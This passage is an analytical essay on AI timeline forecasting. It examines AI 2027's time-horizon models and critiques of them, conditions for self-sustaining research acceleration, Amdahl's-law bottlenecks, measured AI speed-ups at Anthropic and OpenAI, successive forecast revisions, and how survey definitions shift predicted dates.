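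This answers the sloth example well, but the model is still insensitive at realistic starting points. If the start and the threshold matter so little, the date depends mostly on the first doubling time and the 10%. Lifland told AXRP that he had chosen the 10% crudely, because it seemed roughly reasonable, and the original model included no uncertainty about it. Mowshowitz, who defends the forecast overall, agrees that it should have included more uncertainty.

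As with sigmoids, past data can't settle whether a superexponential is the right curve. titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's time horizons. The first was a superexponential in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last, and the second sped up more gently. They fit the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first reaches an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

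titotal also ran the research speed-up backwards. If progress accelerates as AI improves, it must have been slower when AI was worse, and the model implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. To match both that estimate and the starting multiplier of 1.1, titotal calculates, the multiplier for a superhuman coder would have to be about 1.17, which is hardly any speed-up at all.

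The AI 2027 writers replied that they had relied more on another model, called benchmarks and gaps. It begins when AI reaches what they consider the best human's score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold and adds the forecasters' estimates of how long AI will take to overcome the remaining obstacles, such as working with much larger codebases. By titotal's count, the central estimates allow about 18 months for the time-horizon step and 24.5 months for the obstacles.

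This model does depend less on the superexponential, but mainly because direct guesses replace part of the curve. titotal found that the forecasters had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores but entered their own dates into the simulation instead. Lifland replied that the fitted curve had informed those dates. Even in the exponential simulations, the starting doubling time had fallen to about three months by that stage, so some acceleration remained.

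### Do long tasks share the same skills?

Lifland's main argument for shorter doublings is that long tasks depend on general skills, such as planning, noticing mistakes and changing approach. An AI may have to learn many unrelated things to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but one that can already carry out a hundred-year project probably needs few new skills for a five-hundred-year project. Getting slightly better at correcting mistakes would also help at every stage of the work.

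Mowshowitz compares this to a person who can sustain an effort for a year and so has solved most of the problems of sustaining it for ten. People age and their priorities change, but an AI need not have those problems. Errors could still accumulate over a long project, so his argument depends on the AI being able to recover from them.

titotal doubts that longer tasks get easier in this way. The internet is full of tutorials and worked examples for short tasks and has far fewer for long ones, which matters a lot for systems that learn from huge amounts of data. An amateur might complete a week-long programming job by following tutorials, but a year-long job usually calls for somebody with years of experience.

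Neither side has a measurement that settles this. Under the 10% rule, an AI would take about 63% as long to go from one working month to two as from one day to two (0.9 to the power of 4.4, the number of doublings between a day and a working month). Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, which shows that doublings needn't be equally hard. But the leading systems have already passed that range, and the finding gives no reason to expect a steady 10% reduction.

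Lifland also expects that an AI will eventually do practically every task better than the best human, whatever the task's length. He argues that its success rate would then be close to 100% at every length, making its horizon infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become superexponential before then. The forecasters' original write-up was more cautious, noting that METR's measure counts absolute success, so even a superhuman AI would have a finite horizon if its success rate kept falling with length. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish when growth would become superexponential. Growth could stay exponential until the horizon reaches a century, well past the thresholds that most forecasters use.

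### What the later model changed

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, though not titotal's view that such forecasts have little value. In a spring 2025 update, he included uncertainty about how much each doubling shortens. By titotal's account, he also allowed growth to stay exponential for a while before becoming faster than exponential. The AI Futures Project later built a new model, which Lifland described in the AXRP interview published in August 2026.

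The new model relates the time horizon to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. Progress can therefore slow down when investment does, even if the horizon is superexponential in effective compute. How much each doubling shortens now varies widely between simulations. If each doubling took only 1% less time than the last, starting from four months, the horizon would become infinite after 400 months, and the seven doublings after the first would take 27 months instead of the 28 they would take at a constant pace. The forecasters also replaced the superhuman coder with a less demanding milestone, the automated coder, which has to replace a company's human programmers but not an imaginary workforce with 30 times as many people working 30 times as fast.

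The most important correction is to the old model's assumption that if AI makes researchers twice as productive, software improves twice as fast. Lifland now considers this wrong because ideas get harder to find as the field advances. In his extreme example, an AI that made research a million times faster would still achieve little if algorithms were already almost perfect. In the corrected model, AI speeds up progress much less in the years before the automated coder arrives, which is one reason the forecasters moved their dates later.

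The new model also separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and interpreting the results. Lifland thinks unlimited coding ability alone would make software research only perhaps 15 times as fast, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and find the computing power to run them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so he expects any very rapid acceleration to come mostly from taste.

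### When research speeds itself up

AI can speed up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines acceleration as self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

The condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Call the efficiency of today's algorithms *A*. A rise in *A* affects how quickly researchers find further improvements in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it produces more capable AI, which helps with the search. Acceleration sustains itself if

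direct effect + (effect of *A* on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1

Suppose that a 1% rise in *A* directly raises the flow of improvements by 0.4%. It also raises capability by 0.5%, and each 1% rise in capability raises the flow by another 0.8%. The total rise in the flow is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8%. When *A* doubles, improvements arrive 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 times as fast. They would have to arrive twice as fast to keep *A* growing at the same percentage rate, so its growth rate falls by about 13%.

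If AI becomes twice as useful for research, the total rises to 1.2. Doubling *A* now makes improvements arrive 2.3 times as fast, so the growth rate rises by 15% and the next doubling takes 13% less time. If the total stayed at 1.2, *A* would reach infinity at a finite date, for the same reason as before. A curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last has a total of 1.15.

Lifland's new model has an equivalent condition. Suppose that making software ten times as efficient requires 100 times as much accumulated research. Progress accelerates if that gain also produces AI that does more than 100 times as much research. If the AI does only 30 times as much, progress slows unless people add researchers or computing power.

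Full automation of AI research therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the machines might find each improvement harder than the last, or run short of computing power.

They also expect growth spurts, because AI will help with some kinds of research more than others. If code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. A loop may also be strong only for narrow skills. AI could get much better at optimising programs, where results are easy to check, while improving much more slowly at the harder-to-check work that matters to most of the economy.

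### Amdahl's law

Steve Newman made the best-known argument from bottlenecks, which AI 2027's reply to critics summarises. AI 2027's takeoff forecast, which covers the time after the superhuman coder, estimates how long humans alone would need for each stage and divides by the speed-up from AI. A stage that would take humans three years takes about seven months at five times the pace. By Newman's reckoning, humans alone would need about a hundred years to reach superintelligence, and AI 2027 compresses this into a year or less, a speed-up of about 250 times.

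Newman objected that almost every part of the research would have to speed up by about that much. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The table shows what happens when AI makes part of the work a thousand times as fast.

| Share of work made 1,000 times as fast | Overall speed-up |
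|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 99.7% | 250 |

AI would have to speed up 99.7% of the work a thousandfold to reach Newman's factor of 250. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, overall progress can't be more than ten times as fast, however good AI becomes at everything else.

The AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the largest speed-ups in the forecast come after AI is better than the best humans at every part of AI research, so no part of the work has to wait for a human. He compares this to pure mathematics, which needs hardly any computing power. If there were a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times as fast, he would expect the field to progress more than a thousand times as fast. He accepts that tasks AI can't do would matter at the earlier, superhuman-coder stage.

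Greenblatt's reply removes human labour as the bottleneck, but not experiments, and he says the real dispute should be about computing power. If researchers spend 20% of their time waiting for experiments that nobody can run faster, their work can speed up at most fivefold. If better judgement makes each experiment as useful as a hundred of today's, the wait shrinks to 0.2% of the original total time and the limit rises to 500-fold.

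Greenblatt thinks such a gain is possible. He guesses that the best employee of an AI company uses computing power about ten times as well as the median one. An AI two further tenfold steps ahead would use it a hundred times as well as the best employee, though he acknowledges that this extrapolates well beyond the human range. Newman's objection holds only if research taste stops improving long before that point, or if even perfect taste would leave many large experiments unavoidable.

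### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the current feedback loop with Epoch's capabilities index. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has the combined effort of researchers and computing power. They estimate that tripling efficiency raises the index by about seven points. For AI to replace the growth in effort, those seven points would have to triple research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point. Their rough estimate since coding agents arrived is 9% per point, so seven points make research only about 1.9 times as productive. On this estimate, the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, although they think it is getting stronger.

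The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey claimed gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave about four times. The 15% requirement is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and everything else stays the same, the requirement falls to about 7%, which the present loop already meets.

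Tadepalli also concludes that efficiency is important, using a different model. In this model, progress accelerates by itself only if AI improves in two ways at once. AI has to take over more research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will limit the pace of research. It also has to do its tasks with less computing power, or a fixed number of chips will have to cover more and more work. Tadepalli measures each improvement by how many times it doubles when cumulative research doubles, and both figures have to exceed one.

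| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over more tasks | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Using less computing power per task | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both together | | | 49% |

The 49% figure is the share of simulations that meet both conditions, given ranges of inputs that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The share rises from 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which would make an explosion less likely.

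These results don't contradict those of Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether AI is useful enough now. Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually become useful enough if recent rates of improvement continued. Both answers depend heavily on how fast efficiency is improving at the leading companies, which outsiders can't measure well.

### Anthropic and OpenAI measure their own research

METR's assessment of Anthropic offers more direct evidence of a speed-up. METR estimates that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, the figure that supporters of acceleration cite most. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it calls that share uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no convincing evidence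 of a major bottleneck in the next year. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

A 1.9-fold speedup in overall progress implies a larger speedup in research because, as Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, AI assistance doesn't directly give a company more chips or data. Whitfill and colleagues attribute 46% of time-horizon growth to algorithms. If algorithms had been responsible for the same share of overall progress, and the contribution from compute didn't change, algorithmic progress would have to become about three times as fast. Research work would have to speed up even more because ideas get harder to find.

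Even so, a faster pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic was also hiring people and adding computing power, and a self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating progress even if those stopped growing. One comparison between two periods also can't show that the pace is still rising. A horizon that starts with a four-month doubling time and follows AI 2027's 10% rule grows about 1.6 times as fast after 15 months, roughly the time between the midpoints of METR's two periods. METR's estimate is compatible with both that curve and a single step to a new, steady rate. On his blog, TheZvi, Mowshowitz reads the estimate as putting AI several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline.

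Anthropic's own September study had been more cautious and found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. METR's assessment came out in November and drew on unreleased models, so it is the better guide to the most recent months. Anthropic's study also introduced an index of research automation. Tadepalli reports that the company's researchers divided its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though still under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures how much of the work AI leads, which can rise quickly without the work going much faster.

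At OpenAI, agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled to 46% between March and October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports a survey of what researchers would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as the full team without agents, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. These stated preferences, which don't measure output, suggest a much smaller effect than the fourfold gain in Anthropic's report.

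In September, before METR's assessment and OpenAI's newer figures came out, Naam (2026) made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, arguing that AI's performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. OpenAI has since reported that success rates doubled, which makes that hard to maintain for short tasks. His doubts are more convincing for work that needs high reliability. The same data imply that the 80% horizon barely moved, and an AI that fails more than half of its half-day assignments still needs people to check and repair its work.

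## How much the choice of curve moves the date

In the running example, a time horizon has to double seven times to grow from 16 hours to a working year of 2,048 hours. The table applies the assumptions from the earlier sections to that example, counting from May 2026, when METR published the 16-hour figure. The last column raises the threshold to three working years.

| Assumption | Months to one working year | Date | Months to three working years |
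|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 89 days | 20 | January 2028 | 25 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | 21 | February 2028 | 24 |
| Random jumps of 3.5 doublings, averaging 4 months per doubling (median) | 23 | April 2028 | 37 |
| Every doubling takes 4 months | 28 | September 2028 | 34 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% more | 38 | July 2029 | 51 |
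| Compute growth halves | 38–56 | July 2029 to January 2031 | 47–69 |
| Every doubling takes 196 days | 45 | February 2030 | 55 |
| Ceiling of 2,000 hours | Never | Never | Never |

The wait in the compute row is longer if algorithmic progress slows down along with compute.

Every assumption except the ceiling puts the one-year horizon between January 2028 and January 2031, and all of these dates count as short timelines. Someone who accepts the measure and the threshold can't get a long timeline from a modest change to the curve. Each doubling would have to take almost 18 years to move the date to 2150, which is roughly Hanson's median. Anyone who expects so long a wait must either expect growth to nearly stop or doubt that a one-year horizon on software tasks would be human-level AI.

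The choice between METR's fastest and slowest doubling times moves the date by 25 months. If the doubling time starts at four months, the date moves by 17 months depending on whether each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the last. A constant 89-day doubling time gives almost the same date as the accelerating curve, but the two then diverge. The accelerating curve completes twenty doublings in 35 months, while the constant one takes 58.

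Tripling the threshold from one working year to three requires log2(3), or about 1.6, more doublings. This delays the date by about 6 months if every doubling takes four months, but by only 3 months on the accelerating curve and nearly 13 on the slowing one. On the curve with jumps, the delay is 14 months, because two jumps take the horizon to exactly one working year and any higher threshold requires a third. If growth starts at one doubling every four months but levels off at 5,000 hours, the horizon reaches one working year after 31 months and never reaches three.

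### Why the AI Futures Project changed its dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their forecasts many times. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists their past median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

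| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when work on AI 2027 began, and Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's overall timing was similar to that median. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Lifland started out much more sceptical, partly because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards short timelines. In 2022 he moved his median ten years earlier after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks.

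Both men moved their dates later during 2025. Wiblin (2026), on the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a similar but wider shift, from enthusiasm after the first reasoning models to longer forecasts in the second half of the year. Lifland cites corrections to his model in July, evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and early results from the replacement model in November. These reasons had little to do with the trend in time horizons.

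The 2026 revisions went the other way, and they had more to do with the curve. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update gives several reasons:

- METR's new task collection showed faster growth than the old one.
- Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend that began in 2024.
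- The forecasters shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland).
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

They don't say how much each reason contributed, but a rough calculation separates the effects of the last two for Kokotajlo. The longest 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours that April, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Going from 1.5 hours to three working years takes 12 doublings, while reaching one working year takes 10.4.

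| Doubling time and threshold | Months if every doubling is equal | Months if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months, three years | 66.0 | 39.5 |
| 4 months, three years | 48.0 | 28.7 |
| 4 months, one year | 41.7 | 26.7 |

The faster doubling time moves the date 18 months earlier on the exponential curve and 11 months earlier on the accelerating one. The lower threshold then moves it another 6 months earlier on the exponential and 2 on the accelerating curve. Most of the change comes from the doubling time on both curves, even though Kokotajlo cut his threshold by two thirds. The accelerating curve gives July 2029 before the changes and June 2028 after them, which is fairly close to his published medians. The match is partly luck, because his actual model includes many other effects.

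The effect of the new data is harder to separate, because the data also contributed to the shorter doubling time. Their only independent effect is on the starting point. If the starting horizon is twice as long as expected, the forecast needs one fewer doubling.

Lifland's case is simpler because the update mentions no change to his threshold. His doubling time fell by 18%, which shortens the nearly six years between April 2026 and early 2032 by about 13 months. His median moved by about a year and a half, so the newer data and everything else account for the remaining half year or so.

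### Forecasting from coding speed and revenue

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become less willing to rely on time horizons alone. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It also says that disagreement about superexponential growth can produce vastly different dates. They therefore added two other measures: the revenue of the leading AI company, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

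The uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

5 months × log2(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

That gives a date of about May 2028. If the threshold is an uplift of 32, as the full model suggests, the date is only about four months later. The forecasters prefer this method partly because they think its threshold is much less uncertain.

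However, the present value is much more uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and METR thought the study's figures were too low. Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4 in an internal survey. The wait is 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4. As gains over 1, these values are 0.04 and 3, which differ by a factor of 75, almost as much as the factor of 80 between Lifland's and Jurkovic's original thresholds for the time horizon. The new method moves much of the uncertainty from the end of the curve to the beginning, where more surveys and experiments could reduce it.

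Lifland and colleagues found that all three methods gave similar dates, which made them slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because all three methods feed the same larger model and a mistake about future compute growth would affect them all. The forecasters also chose the inputs themselves. They admit that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before settling his own inputs.

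Overall, the August update made their timelines slightly shorter. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. The AI Futures Project had not published a newer timelines update by late November 2026.

A reader commenting on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged, even though Kokotajlo's median for top-expert AI was now less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

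### Why larger groups give later dates

Surveys of larger groups usually give later dates, but their questions are about different events. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for AI Impacts in October 2023 and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The website Metaculus combines forecasts from volunteers.

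| Forecast | Median | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | A company would give up its human programmers before its AI coders |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | One AI system meets a list of criteria that includes robotics |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | 2050 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
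| Grace and colleagues, all tasks, 2023 | 2047 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| Grace and colleagues, all occupations, 2023 | 2116 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people |

The effect of a stricter definition on the date depends on the curve. Moving from an automated coder to top-expert AI adds only about a year to Kokotajlo's forecast, because he expects AI to speed up its own development. For someone who expects steady or slowing progress, the same step could take decades.

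The Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But the experts also expect slower growth than METR's trend implies. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight requires 2.4 doublings, which would take 10 months at METR's recent pace and 16 months at its slower long-run pace.

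If "2030" means the middle of the year, the experts' answer implies a doubling time of about 21 months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach one working year in 2044, so slow growth could account for most of the time until 2050 in their forecast. The superforecasters' answer implies a doubling time of about 11 months, and the horizon would reach one working year in late 2035. Their median for AGI is 2047, so the remaining eleven years or so must be due to the stricter definition or a later slowdown.

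This division is rough, because the panel didn't forecast a one-year horizon. The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They expected the 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling every seven months, but growth would then have to slow abruptly for the horizon to take until 2030 to reach eight hours. Some of them may have thought the eight-hour question required more than METR's fitted horizon does.

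The 2050 date is also conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. The unconditional chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so interpolating gives an unconditional median of about 2057, roughly seven years later.

Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it. Anyone who expects such action has reason to expect later dates, even if they accept everything else in the model.

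In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the largest gap is between the question about tasks and the question about occupations, which produced a median 69 years later. Adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions told respondents to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would use it. The definitions don't easily explain it either, since an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, though they note that the occupations question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Another difference is that only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

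The form of the answer also changes the forecast. The survey's 50% date for machines doing every task was 17 years away when researchers named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for given years. This 17-year difference is larger than any in the table of curves except the one produced by the ceiling.

The researchers also answered a version of Hanson's question about progress in their own area, which gave a median wait of 19 years. That is slightly less than the 24 years from asking directly about all tasks and far less than the 93 years for all occupations. A belief that progress has been slow therefore doesn't explain the 2116 date.

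80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that 33 superforecasters used Metaculus's definition of AGI in 2022 and gave a median estimate of only a 25% chance by 2048. Since the definition was the same, the difference from Metaculus's forecast must come from who was forecasting and when. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, and Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI. The definition's robotics requirement may make it harder to meet than doing most remote jobs, but it doesn't require long projects or original scientific insight, so in those respects it may be too easy.

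Adoption matters more for forecasts of jobs and economic growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about the pace of AI progress.

Forecasters can also agree about benchmark results but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who have a crucial disagreement about how well benchmarks track progress towards replacing workers. METR (2025) found something similar when it asked experts and superforecasters what would change their minds about a threefold acceleration in AI development. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median probability would rise to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. Superhuman scores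 on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench would make little difference, because many already expected them by 2027.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace predicted in their AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

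The result for time horizons depends on the forecast used. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central simulation that matched the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the forecasters' original published curve, which contained an error.

In their August update, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. They had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may explain part of the rise. In qualitative terms, they consider the scenario's section on mid-2026 less accurate, because China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

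A pace can be converted into a date. The scenario allowed 1.75 years from its publication in April 2025 to an automated coder at the start of 2027, so

date = 2025.25 + 1.75 / pace

At 75% of the scenario's pace, the date is mid-2027, and at 60% it is early 2028. Both dates assume that the rest of the scenario continues at the same relative pace. But most of AI 2027's acceleration comes in 2027, so the grades so far test the scenario's first two years better than they test the step that makes its timeline so short. When the forecasters allowed for slower growth in compute and staff in their February analysis, the start of that step moved from late 2027 to mid-2028, and its end moved from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

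Epoch AI analysed a survey in which a larger group of 421 forecasters made predictions for 2025. Half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so most had fairly short timelines.

| Measure for 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
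| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, but they predicted about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Those with longer timelines did slightly better than the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant. A good record on one-year benchmark forecasts therefore doesn't show whose date for human-level AI is right.

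Experts outside this group have more often underestimated benchmark scores. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* recorded a median expert forecast of 14% for the best 2026 score on a set of hard programming problems, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader cautioned in a comment that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had already solved three between them.

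The same thing happened with time horizons. The panel forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was already close in May, at 3.1 hours. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and subject experts had given it 8.6%.

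Researchers have also moved some dates later. Grace and colleagues asked again about 18 milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and the newer forecasts were later for 15 of them. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance.
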